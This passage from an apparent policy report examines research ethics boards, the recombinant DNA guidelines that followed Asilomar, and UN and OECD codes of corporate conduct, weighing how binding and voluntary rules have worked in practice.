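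Three boards are too few to give a failure rate, and the investigators had picked boards that asked for relatively little initial paperwork. But the test shows that a dishonest sponsor could get past at least one real board. A sponsor that fails with one board may also try another. BioWorld reported that Congressman Bart Stupak called this practice "IRB shopping" at the hearing on the test.

Review boards can reach different decisions about the same study. Lee Green and colleagues sought approval for one observational study at 43 Veterans Affairs sites and reported what happened in *Health Services Research* in 2006. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it expedited review, 31 required full review and one rejected it as too risky. The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. Local circumstances might explain some of the variation, but they are unlikely to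 explain why one site exempted the study and another rejected it.

The undercover team also found weaknesses in the government's checks. It registered its fake board with HHS and named that board in an assurance for its fake company. HHS approved the assurance, which would have let the company apply for federal research money. Officials told the team that they did not check whether the information in such applications was true. OHRP later warned on its website that neither registration nor an assurance means that it has evaluated a board's competence.

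### What inspections show

The GAO's 2023 report is the fullest account of how the government supervises boards. Its auditors analysed registrations, drug applications and 12 years of inspection records. They also questioned 11 experts, seven stakeholder organizations and 11 organizations that run boards, a sample too small to represent the field.

| Fiscal years 2010–2021 | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
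| Completed inspections | 1,599 | 88 |
| Average per year | 133 | 7 |
| Routine inspections | 1,469 | 29 |
| Typical scope | Up to three protocols, plus minutes and interviews | 30 to 50 studies, plus minutes, interviews and one or two board meetings |

OHRP told the auditors that it aimed for three to four routine inspections a year, but it averaged fewer than three. Each year it inspected less than 1 per cent of the boards it oversees. It had about 21 staff, three or four of whom worked on compliance.

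The FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 4 per cent of its inspections, while OHRP found that the board had broken the rules in 52 per cent of its routine inspections. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the FDA counts lesser violations separately. Still, OHRP sends larger teams that read far more files, so the FDA may be missing problems on its shorter visits.

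Neither agency has measured how well boards protect people. The auditors found no validated way to do it, although federal bodies had been recommending since 1998 that someone develop one. Researchers, sponsors and institutions also protect people, so a board's own contribution is hard to isolate. Almost all comparable research goes through review, which leaves no obvious control group. Measurements may also miss some of the benefit, because researchers may drop or redesign a dangerous study before they submit it.

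Researchers have proposed giving boards mock protocols with known ethical flaws, auditing their meetings, and asking research subjects whether they felt protected. Mock protocols seem especially useful because they would test a board's judgment directly, much as the 2009 investigation did. There is good evidence that boards change studies and sometimes miss serious problems, but no reliable estimate of how much harm they prevent.

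### Two deaths and what regulators did

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999. He had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder and had volunteered for a safety study that offered him no treatment. The university's review board had approved the trial. The FDA later found that the researchers had failed to promptly report serious side effects in earlier volunteers. The consent form didn't mention that monkeys had died after receiving high doses of a similar virus. The director of the institute that ran the trial held a stake in a company with a commercial interest in the research.

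The FDA halted the institute's gene therapy trials in January 2000, and in 2005 the university paid about $517,000 to settle the Justice Department's claims. A more careful first review would have solved only part of the problem, because a board can't act on side effects that nobody reports to it. In June 2000 HHS created OHRP to replace an older office inside the NIH, hoping to give the oversight of human research more standing.

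Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old who worked at Johns Hopkins University, died in June 2001 after inhaling hexamethonium in an asthma study there. OHRP, then a new office, concluded that the researcher and the board had missed published evidence, some of it decades old, that the chemical could damage the lungs. It also found that the board did not discuss most new protocols individually at its meetings. On 19 July it used its strongest power and suspended the university's assurance, which stopped nearly all federally supported human research at the largest recipient of NIH grants. It lifted the suspension within a week, on condition that boards review most of the studies again.

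In the Hopkins case, a funding condition let OHRP stop almost all of the university's research without going to court. OHRP has since been much more reluctant to use this power. According to its officials, it imposed no restrictions on any board or institution for the violations it found from 2010 to 2021. The FDA restricted eight boards over the same period.

A trial of premature babies shows how hard some cases are to judge. From 2004 to 2009, researchers at 22 sites compared two levels of oxygen, both within the medical guidelines of the time. Babies on the lower level had lower rates of an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more of them died. In 2013 OHRP found that the consent documents approved at the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, had not described these foreseeable risks. OHRP then put its enforcement on hold while it worked out what "reasonably foreseeable"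 should mean. It issued draft guidance in 2014, which it was still finalizing in January 2023.

### Criticisms and replies

Delay is probably the most common complaint. The GAO cites a 2019 RAND study of 263 boards, in which full review took an average of about 25 days at government boards and 44 at university boards. In the GAO's own small sample, two independent boards took about three weeks and two boards tied to institutions took about 18 weeks. If a treatment works, delay makes patients wait longer for it. But much of the delay seems to occur because boards meet rarely and rely on busy volunteers, and more staff could fix that without weakening the review. University boards also sometimes try to improve a study's design, which takes longer and may or may not be worth the extra time.

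Critics also say that boards spend too much effort on paperwork. Inspectors may encourage this, since the failings that the FDA cited most often in its formal letters to boards were poor minutes and missing written procedures. The private body that accredits research programmes also mainly examines policies and records, and doesn't audit boards' decisions. Inspectors need minutes to tell whether a board discussed a risk or whether a member with a conflict of interest voted, but good minutes don't ensure that the board made a good decision.

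Conflicts of interest are a more serious problem because they can affect the decision itself. The GAO describes a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions. Of those who reported a conflict, 25 per cent had voted on a protocol in which they had one. Twenty per cent did not always disclose their conflicts, down from 45 per cent in a similar study ten years earlier. Federal rules require individual members with a conflict to stand aside, but they don't require anyone to manage the conflicts of the organization that runs the board.

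This matters more as independent boards review a growing share of research. They made up 2 per cent of registered boards in 2021, but their share of the drug research in the FDA's data rose from 25 per cent in 2012 to 48 per cent in 2021. The pandemic may have inflated the 2021 share by slowing research at universities. Private equity firms have bought and merged many of these boards, and in 2021 two companies, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92 per cent of the independent boards' share, or roughly 44 per cent of all the drug research in the data.

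Most of the experts the GAO interviewed worried that investors' interest in profit and speed could weaken protections for research subjects. A for-profit board has a reason to please the sponsors who pay it. Defenders point out that these boards often have better-trained staff and meet more frequently. Some bar their sales staff from board meetings and their board members from owning shares in the company. University boards have conflicts of interest too, because their universities want the grants.

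Commercial ownership creates a risk that regulators should watch, but there isn't good evidence that it makes reviews worse on average. Seven per cent of the FDA's inspections of independent boards led to official action, compared with 4 per cent overall, though the agency did not choose boards at random. In the 2009 test, both the worst review and the two careful ones came from independent boards.

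Social scientists and historians have a different objection, that boards apply rules designed for medical experiments to interviews and surveys. The historian Zachary Schrag argued in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that officials had imposed these rules without showing that such research needed them. The 2017 revision of the Common Rule partly addressed this criticism by excluding oral history, journalism and biography from its definition of research. It also exempted harmless behavioural experiments on consenting adults, such as having them solve puzzles in a noisy room. Some review still makes sense, because a leaked interview about crime or illegal drug use can ruin someone's life. For many such studies, the revised rule allows a board to limit its review to the privacy protections.

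### Changes since 2023

Critics who want faster review have had some success with the single-board model, in which one board reviews a study for every site. The NIH began to expect this for the multi-site studies it funds in 2018, and the Common Rule has required it for most such research since 2020. Using one board fixes much of the problem that Green and colleagues described, because it prevents conflicting decisions across 43 clinics. But a mistake by that board affects every site. Under the Common Rule, the agency that funds the research either chooses the board or decides whether to accept the lead institution's choice, which limits researchers' ability to seek out a lenient board.

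The GAO's 2023 report made four recommendations, and HHS agreed with all of them. As of the GAO's last updates, in 2024, none was complete. The FDA calculated that inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times what it could manage. It decided to guarantee that frequency only for independent boards.

Federal bodies had made some progress on the recommendation to measure boards' effectiveness. An HHS advisory committee on research protections issued proposals in October 2023, and OHRP and the FDA set up a working group. HHS terminated the committee effective 31 March 2025, according to its *SACHRP Committee* page. Three days later, in *The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP)* (2025), four research ethics organizations (AEREO, PRIM&R, AAHRPP and CARE-Q) urged the administration to "protect and restore" the office.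 Public Citizen, an advocacy group, puts the office's staff at about 10 after the 2025 cuts, compared with about 40 at full strength.

OHRP also lost its director, Molly Klote, in July 2025, after six months in the job. Defino (2025) reports in *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* that she had arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for a staff member to study problems in the Common Rule. HHS is still considering changes to the rule that would reduce the burden on researchers and boards, including wider exemptions, according to its regulatory agenda.

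On 22 June 2026 HHS announced Operation TrialBlazer, a plan to speed up clinical trials. It is partly a response to competition from China, which overtook the United States in its share of early-stage trials in 2021. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the FDA plans to continue work on requiring a single review board for each multi-site trial it regulates, and HHS plans a roundtable on reforming the boards. Most of the plan consists of proposals, draft guidance and voluntary pilots.

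HHS is concerned that it can take well over a year to get from a company's first formal meeting with the FDA to the first enrolled patient. If the RAND averages are typical, board review takes between three and a half and six and a half weeks, so abolishing it would leave most of the delay in place.

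## Recombinant DNA: rules tied to research grants

In the 1970s, American biologists asked for limits on some of their own experiments before they were known to have harmed anyone. The experiments used recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. Within two years the NIH had made safety rules a condition of its grants, much as it had done with ethics review in 1966. Congress considered extending the rules to everyone, including private companies, but never did. The case tests whether a binding rule can be adopted without identifiable victims, and whether a rule attached to grants can reach companies that don't take them.

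### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

The dispute began with an experiment planned in 1971. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. After his student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack worried about putting such genes into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, such as *E. coli*. Fredrickson (1991) adds in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that scientists already had reason to be uneasy about SV40 because it had contaminated some early batches of polio vaccine.

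In 1973 scientists at a research conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The academy appointed a panel under Berg, which published an open letter in *Science* in July 1974. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The panel also asked the NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. It acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

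Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Compliance was probably easier because the pause did not restrict most research and the panel wanted the meeting held early the next year.

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment, each adding to the one before.

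| Estimated risk | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that throws up droplets |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air from flowing out, bacteria and viruses that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested weakened organisms |

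The participants thought some experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory. These included copying toxin genes and DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They wanted the strictest precautions at the start and expected to revise them as they learned more.

### What the NIH Guidelines require

Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, issued the first NIH Guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare described P1 as a laboratory with standard equipment and P4 as one specially designed for potentially harmful or epidemic pathogens.

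The first version of the NIH Guidelines bound only research that the NIH supported. Other federal agencies soon agreed to require their own grantees to comply. Private companies had no such obligation, but most decided to follow the Guidelines voluntarily, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982).

Each institution applies the rules through an institutional biosafety committee. Under the current version, published in April 2024 (NIH, 2024), the committee needs at least five members. At least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution, whereas an IRB needs only one outsider. The committee reviews the researcher's risk assessment and approves the containment level, which can take some judgment. For example, a laboratory may grow dengue virus in cells at the second of today's four biosafety levels, but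 the NIH recommends stricter containment for infecting animals with it.

As with IRBs, riskier work gets more review. A few experiments need approval from the committee and the NIH's director. Many others need only the committee's approval before they start. Researchers can begin low-risk work as soon as they have notified the committee, and some experiments are exempt.

The Guidelines now cover all recombinant DNA research at any institution that gets NIH support for such research, including projects the NIH doesn't fund. *NIH Guidelines Overview*, a set of training slides from Nova Southeastern University, explains that biosafety means little unless every investigator at an institution observes it. A company can therefore come under the rules by accepting an NIH grant for recombinant DNA research. Some human trials also fall under the Guidelines because they use material developed with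 NIH money and the institution that developed it takes part.

If an institution breaks the rules, the NIH can suspend, limit or end its funding for recombinant DNA research. It can also require the institution to get NIH approval before starting any or all such projects. A violation by one laboratory can therefore cause others at the same institution to lose their grants. The NIH has no funding to withdraw from companies it does not support, but it invites them to follow the Guidelines voluntarily and offers procedures for protecting their trade secrets.

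### Why the bills of 1977 failed

Several bills in Congress would have closed this gap. Of the two that made the most progress, Senator Edward Kennedy's S. 1217 went further. It would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that six of the commission's 11 members would have been non-biologists.

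Many researchers had initially wanted a federal law. In 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to stop DNA research at Harvard. Harvard and MIT suspended their P3 experiments at the city council's request while an eight-member citizens' board studied the issue. Researchers feared that other towns and states would each write their own restrictions, so in early 1977 they urged Congress to set uniform rules for universities and industry.

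They objected, however, to much of what Congress proposed. Harvard lobbied for a clause that would let federal rules override local ones, and withdrew its support for a House bill after an amendment softened its language. Representative Harley Staggers then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. Other supporters of a federal law wanted communities to remain free to set stricter standards, so they disagreed with Harvard over one of the law's main provisions.

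Scientists also had less reason to fear strict local rules. In February 1977 Cambridge let the research resume under an ordinance only slightly stricter than the NIH Guidelines, as Time's *Doomsday* reported. That fear had been a reason to seek a federal law, so the mild outcome made one seem less necessary.

Meanwhile, scientists were becoming less worried about the research. No one had found evidence of harm, and laboratories were developing bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. Opponents of the bills argued that a new bureaucracy would slow useful research to prevent a danger that might not exist. S. 1217 and a House bill introduced in 1978 both got through committee, but neither reached the floor. In 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson III proposed only that companies and others outside the Guidelines notify the government of their work, but Congress took no action on that either.

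It is hard to say how much each factor mattered. Lobbying clearly shaped the House legislation, but the lobbyists' case was much easier to make once the risk looked smaller. The lack of victims probably helped them too. When Congress put ethics review into statute in 1974, it could point to the hundreds of men wronged in the Tuskegee study, while supporters of the DNA bills could point only to possible harm.

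The NIH's rule for its grantees shows that a binding rule can be adopted before anyone has been harmed. The case is weaker evidence that a statute can pass only after someone has been. Opposition to the bills was growing as estimates of the risk fell, so they might have failed even after a minor accident.

### How the NIH relaxed the rules

By 1978 the NIH had concluded that the original Guidelines were stricter than necessary. It issued a looser version that December and added a procedure for further changes. Anyone could comment on a proposed change before the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee discussed it in public, and the NIH director made the final decision.

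In January 1980 the NIH lowered the containment requirements for some experiments with a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 per cent of recombinant DNA studies used. Many researchers who used the strain no longer had to send the NIH details of their experiments and could notify their local committee instead. In July 1981 the agency exempted research with the strain from the Guidelines.

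In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed going further and turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The advisory committee published its own version of the proposal in December. Two months later it voted 17 to 3 for an alternative by Susan Gottesman, which kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and kept prior review for certain experiments. The NIH adopted Gottesman's alternative in April 1982.

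Grant conditions are easy to change, which helped here because the early rules had turned out to be too strict for much of the research. But a funder could just as easily loosen rules because its grantees found them inconvenient, and in 1981 a binding rule came fairly close to becoming voluntary again.

### Did Asilomar ask too narrow a question?

Critics objected early on that the scientists had defined the problem themselves. According to *Germ Line Gene Editing*, Kennedy complained that the conference participants "were making public policy" "in private". Another critic compared the scientists to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade.

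The summary statement partly supports this criticism. It is almost entirely about preventing accidents. Berg and his colleagues did not discuss biological weapons, whether people should alter human genes, or who should make such decisions. Berg knew there were wider questions. Before the conference he had corresponded with Leon Kass, who wrote about the social consequences of the new biology.

In the scientists' defence, they had called the meeting to decide whether they could safely resume particular experiments. They understood containment and could act on it quickly. They also called their conclusions provisional and left national bodies to write the rules. Outsiders later gained more influence. In December 1978 the NIH added 14 members to its advisory committee, six of whom were not biologists. In Cambridge, a review by ordinary citizens led to rules close to the NIH's own, which suggests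 that the scientists had not badly misjudged safety.

This defence is less convincing on the wider questions. Biologists are well placed to judge whether a weakened bacterium can survive in a drain, but their training gives them no special authority over what society should use genetic engineering for. Starting with containment also affected later decisions. In 1982, the advisory committee considered banning the use of recombinant DNA in weapons but left the matter to the existing international treaty.

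The conference didn't protect scientists from political pressure either. Newspapers had paid little attention to recombinant DNA before Asilomar, but afterwards they ran alarming headlines, and Kennedy held hearings within two months. Fredrickson describes about five years of recrimination before relations between scientists and the public recovered. The scientists' open discussion of the dangers helped create demand for a law that many of them then opposed.

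### Biosafety rules in 2025 and 2026

Recent policy has toughened the penalties attached to federal money. In May 2025, President Trump's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* directed agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", such as work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. The order also called for a strategy to control such research done without federal money, and for a legislative proposal to fill any gaps in the government's authority.

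The permanent policy followed on 20 July 2026. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project might produce a more dangerous pathogen, a committee at the researchers' institution must assess it first. A single independent federal body then reviews the project and makes a recommendation to the agency. Violators can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Grant recipients must also accept that their compliance is material to the government's payments, which could expose them to fraud claims if they certify it falsely.

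Institutions that take federal life-science money must also report dangerous research that others pay for. But the policy only "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, though failure to do so might affect their eligibility for future funds. In a footnote, the government acknowledges that it would need a new statute to stop this research at every US organization. Private laboratories still have some binding duties, because separate federal regulations control possession of listed pathogens and toxins regardless of who pays for the work.

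The NIH is also replacing its Guidelines. The draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, would extend them beyond recombinant DNA to naturally occurring pathogens, toxins and other biohazards. The new rules would cover this research at any institution that receives any NIH funding. According to the NIH's comparison of the two sets of rules (2026), a single committee member could approve some lower-risk experiments, but institutions would have to post their incident reports online. Committees have had to publish their meeting minutes since June 2025. The NIH took comments until 19 October and had planned to publish a final policy in the autumn.

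Following the draft would still be a condition of funding, and organizations without that funding would only be "encouraged" to follow it. Almost fifty years after the bills of 1977, the NIH still relies on private companies to comply voluntarily unless they want its money. A similar rule would have even less influence on frontier AI developers, which do not depend on research grants.

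## International codes of corporate responsibility

The NIH could make biologists follow safety rules because it paid for their research. No international body has similar power over multinational companies. Since the 1970s the United Nations has tried three times to set rules for how these companies treat workers, communities and host countries. The first two attempts failed, and the third has been under negotiation since 2014. Nearly all the international standards for companies are voluntary, including some that governments wrote.

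### The UN code of conduct

The first attempt at an international code of corporate conduct followed a scandal over ITT, an American telecommunications company that had interfered in Chilean politics. In 1972 President Salvador Allende complained to the UN General Assembly about the power of such companies. In 1976 a UN commission set up a working group to write a code of conduct for transnational corporations, which control operations in more than one country. Sauvant (2015), in *The Negotiations of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations*, explains why the talks failed, drawing on interviews with negotiators and his own work on the code as a UN official.

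Governments wanted different things from the United Nations code of conduct for transnational corporations. Developing countries hosted many foreign companies but owned few, so they wanted the code to restrict companies without limiting their own power to regulate. Western governments mainly wanted limits on host governments, such as a duty to pay compensation for seized property. Socialist countries wanted to exempt their own state enterprises. Seven years into the talks, the draft from the United Nations (1983) still had competing definitions of a transnational corporation in square brackets.

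Meanwhile, Western governments were adopting milder rules through other organisations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members were mostly rich democracies, issued voluntary guidelines for multinational companies in 1976. The International Labour Organization followed with a voluntary declaration in 1977. Negotiators finished each text in under 18 months. Trade unions had been pressing their governments about jobs moving abroad, and the new texts relieved some of that pressure. Kari Tapiola, who took part in the UN talks as a trade union official, later called the OECD Guidelines a "pre-emptive strike" against the UN code.

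During the 1980s developing countries became less interested in controlling foreign companies and more interested in attracting them. The debt crisis that began in Mexico in 1982 had left many of these countries short of money, and foreign investment brought in capital without adding to their debts. The Reagan and Thatcher governments did not want to set guidelines for companies. Western governments were also getting the protection they wanted through bilateral investment treaties, which commit a host country to certain standards in how it treats foreign investors. Many of these treaties let an investor take the host government to binding arbitration. The number of bilateral investment treaties grew from 131 in 1980 to 1,862 by the end of the 1990s.

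*Codifying Corporate Accountability* (Collins, 1990) reported that by 1990 the United States was the main obstacle to an agreement. The chair of the talks offered a compromise that settled the main disputes along lines the developed countries had proposed, but the American and British delegates still opposed it. US officials decided to "quietly build a consensus against further negotiations" and told their diplomats to approach each host country's investment officials, not those who dealt with the UN. By July 1992 neither developed nor developing countries wanted to continue, and the talks formally ended a year later.

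Sauvant thinks governments might have agreed on a modest code around 1980, but only a voluntary one. That seems right, since even the OECD countries, which had much more in common, could not agree on a binding text for companies in 1976.

### The draft Norms of 2003

The second attempt came from legal experts instead of governments. In 1998 a sub-commission that advised the UN Commission on Human Rights set up a working group on transnational corporations. Its members wrote Norms that applied directly to companies and covered workers' rights, the environment, corruption and consumer protection. The Norms also provided for outside monitoring and for compensation to people a company had harmed. Hillemanns reports in *UN Norms on the Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises* that the sub-commission approved them unanimously on 13 August 2003.

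Supporters and critics disagreed about how new the Norms were. Weissbrodt and Kruger (2003), in *Norms on the Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises*, wrote that the Norms restated legal principles that already applied to business. David Weissbrodt had led the drafting. The International Chamber of Commerce and the International Organisation of Employers objected that human rights treaties bind states, and that the Norms would hand governments' duties to companies. Some campaigners thought careful companies should welcome the Norms. According to Human Rights Watch's *U.N.: New Standards for Corporations and Human Rights* (2003), the Norms would "help to level the playing field" for companies that wanted to respect human rights.

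The Commission on Human Rights, whose members were governments, considered the Norms in April 2004. It said that it had not requested them and that they had "no legal standing", and it told the sub-commission not to monitor companies under them. The sub-commission's experts had approved the Norms unanimously, but they did not represent governments, so their vote was a poor guide to what governments would accept.

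### The treaty talks since 2014

In June 2014 the UN Human Rights Council, the commission's successor, voted to begin work on a binding treaty on business and human rights. The resolution, drafted by Ecuador and South Africa, passed by 20 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions. The United States and the European Union countries on the council voted no, so the work began without the support of the home governments of many of the largest multinationals.

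The treaty would bind states, which would then have to regulate companies and give victims a way to seek compensation. Governments have disagreed from the start about which companies it should cover. The 2014 resolution left out purely local businesses. Western governments objected that a dangerous factory harms its workers in the same way whether its owner is foreign or local.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN binding treaty* lists five drafts of the treaty between 2018 and 2023. Governments held three rounds of consultations in April and May 2026 and were still discussing the treaty's basic definitions and scope. They held their twelfth negotiating session from 12 to 16 October. The chair plans to prepare a revised draft in 2027, according to ESCR-Net's *UN Treaty on Business and Human Rights* (2026).

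CIDSE (2026), a network of Catholic development organizations, thought the text still did not adequately address victims' access to justice or companies' accountability across their supply chains. Some participants want to go further, and Huruy (2026), in *Un tribunal pour les multinationales*, reports growing interest in an international court for multinational companies.

Attendance at the talks is a poor measure of support. ESCR-Net reported that more than 70 states took part in the 2025 session, but some say very little. Austria had not spoken once in eleven years, according to *UN-Verhandlungen zu Wirtschaft und Menschenrechten* (2026), a statement from the Austrian campaign group Südwind. Even a finished treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it. If the United States and the large European economies stayed out, victims would gain little new help in suing a parent company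 where it keeps most of its assets.

### How the voluntary instruments work

The OECD Guidelines cover employment, the environment, bribery, taxation and, since 2011, human rights. Companies don't have to follow them, but each government that adheres to them must set up a national contact point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints. Since 2000, any interested party, including a campaign group or an individual, has been able to complain. If the office accepts the complaint, it offers to mediate, but the company can refuse. The office then publishes a statement, which may include recommendations, but it cannot fine the company or order it to pay compensation.

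Two complaints to the British contact point show what this process can achieve. In 2008 the campaign group Survival International complained about Vedanta, a mining company that planned a bauxite mine on hills sacred to the Dongria Kondh people in India. The contact point concluded in 2009 that Vedanta had not properly consulted the Dongria Kondh, but it had no power to stop the mine. India's environment ministry stopped it in 2010. In 2013 the conservation group WWF complained about SOCO, a company exploring for oil in Virunga National Park in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Mediation led SOCO, which also faced strong public pressure, to agree in 2014 to end its operations in the park.

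Results like SOCO's are uncommon. *Remedy Remains Rare* (2015), a review by the campaign network OECD Watch, found that 14 per cent of 250 complaints from communities, individuals and NGOs had led to some beneficial result. Some of the other complaints may have been weak, so even a perfect system might not have led to a benefit in every case. But a company that expects to lose has little reason to take part.

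Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, proposed the UN Global Compact in 1999 and launched it the next year. A company joins when its chief executive writes a letter committing it to principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption. The company must then publish a yearly report on its progress. The Compact does not routinely check whether these reports are true. If a company fails to report, the Compact first lists it as "non-communicating", then expels it if it still does not report. By January 2011 it had expelled about 2,000 companies.

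These expulsions enforce the duty to report, not the principles, so a company with serious labour abuses can usually stay if it files on time, while a small company with a clean record can be expelled for missing the paperwork. The Compact's defenders reply that Annan designed it as a forum where companies could learn from each other, and that stricter entry rules would have kept out those with the most to learn. This is a reasonable defence of the forum, but it also means that outsiders can infer very little about a company's conduct from its membership.

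The third instrument came out of the dispute over the Norms. In 2005 Annan appointed John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist who had helped create the Global Compact, to clarify what human rights standards companies should meet. Ruggie rejected the Norms and spent six years consulting governments, companies and campaigners. The Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed the resulting Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in June 2011.

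The Guiding Principles give states a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, and companies a responsibility to respect human rights. They also call for victims to have access to a remedy. In practice, they mainly require companies to carry out due diligence. A clothing company, for example, would look for forced overtime among its suppliers, change any purchasing deadlines that encouraged it, check whether hours had fallen and report what it had done. The responsibility to respect human rights applies to every company, including those that never endorsed the principles, but no court or complaints office enforces it as such.

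Companies have been slow to adopt the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. In 2020, the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark assessed 229 large companies using public information, and nearly half scored zero on human rights due diligence. Companies may do more than they publish, but reporting is part of following the principles.

### Do companies that sign behave differently?

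Comparing members of a voluntary scheme with non-members can be misleading. Companies that already behave well may join because they can meet its requirements with little effort, which would make the scheme look effective even if it changed nothing. Companies with bad records may also join to improve their reputations, which would make it look harmful.

Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, compared members of the UN Global Compact with non-members among almost 3,000 American companies from 2000 to 2010, using independent ratings of their human rights and environmental records. Members did worse on fundamental matters that were expensive to fix and better only on more superficial ones. They conclude that companies used the UN's good name without making costly changes. Their statistical methods reduce selection bias but can't remove it, because a company may join when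 it expects trouble that the ratings don't yet show. The study is better evidence that membership is an unreliable sign of good conduct than that joining makes companies worse.

Whether a company joins a voluntary code also depends on where it is based. *Globalization and Commitment in Corporate Social Responsibility* (Lim and Tsutsui, 2012) compared participation in the Global Compact and a voluntary reporting scheme across 99 countries from 2000 to 2007. Participation was higher in countries with more ties to international non-governmental organizations. Pressure through these ties mostly produced ceremonial commitments in rich countries and more substantive ones in developing countries.

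Whether companies keep such promises seems to depend partly on regulators. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined American industrial sites that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had poor compliance records.

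Factory audits provide more direct evidence. In the 1990s, after reports of sweatshop conditions, many clothing and shoe brands wrote codes of conduct for their suppliers and sent auditors to check compliance. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) analysed Nike's audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. Conditions at nearly 80 per cent of the suppliers stayed the same or got worse. Factories improved more when Nike also helped them schedule work and run production better.

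A later study, *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke, 2017), supports the value of that kind of help. It followed more than 300 Nike suppliers as some adopted a more efficient production system. At the factories that adopted it, failures to comply with standards, mainly on wages and working hours, fell by 15 percentage points relative to the others. Health and safety did not improve. The benefits were limited to areas where better management and better treatment of workers went together.

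Audits can miss violations. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 supplier audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, when they had less training, or when the supplier paid for the audit. The researchers could not see actual conditions, so some of these differences might reflect real differences between factories.

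An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided this problem. The state already required many industrial plants to hire pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected some of these plants, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely than auditors at the other plants to falsely report a plant as meeting the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution. Audits were mandatory for both groups, so the gain came from changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

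### Vogel and the limits of the market

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, offers an economic explanation for such mixed results in *The Market for Virtue* (2005). He argues that responsible conduct is profitable for some companies in some circumstances. A famous brand may gain by avoiding a scandal, and a company may save money by using less energy. But most customers and investors won't pay much for responsible conduct, and a company that spends far more on it than its rivals risks losing business to them. Vogel concludes that voluntary responsibility can't replace government regulation, and that responsible companies should support laws that hold their competitors to similar standards.

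*Consumer Demand for the Fair Trade Label* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) describes an experiment that fits his argument. The researchers put Fair Trade labels on two popular coffees in 26 American grocery stores, and sales rose by almost 10 per cent compared with the same coffees under a plain label. When they raised the price of the labelled coffees by 8 or 9 per cent, buyers of the more expensive coffee kept buying it, but many buyers of the cheaper one switched to an unlabelled alternative.

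Suppliers also seem to gain little from complying. *Does Compliance Pay?* (Distelhorst and Locke, 2018) found that factories that began complying with labour standards received about 4 per cent more in annual orders on average. That might pay for fire extinguishers and better record-keeping, but probably not for a large rise in wages.

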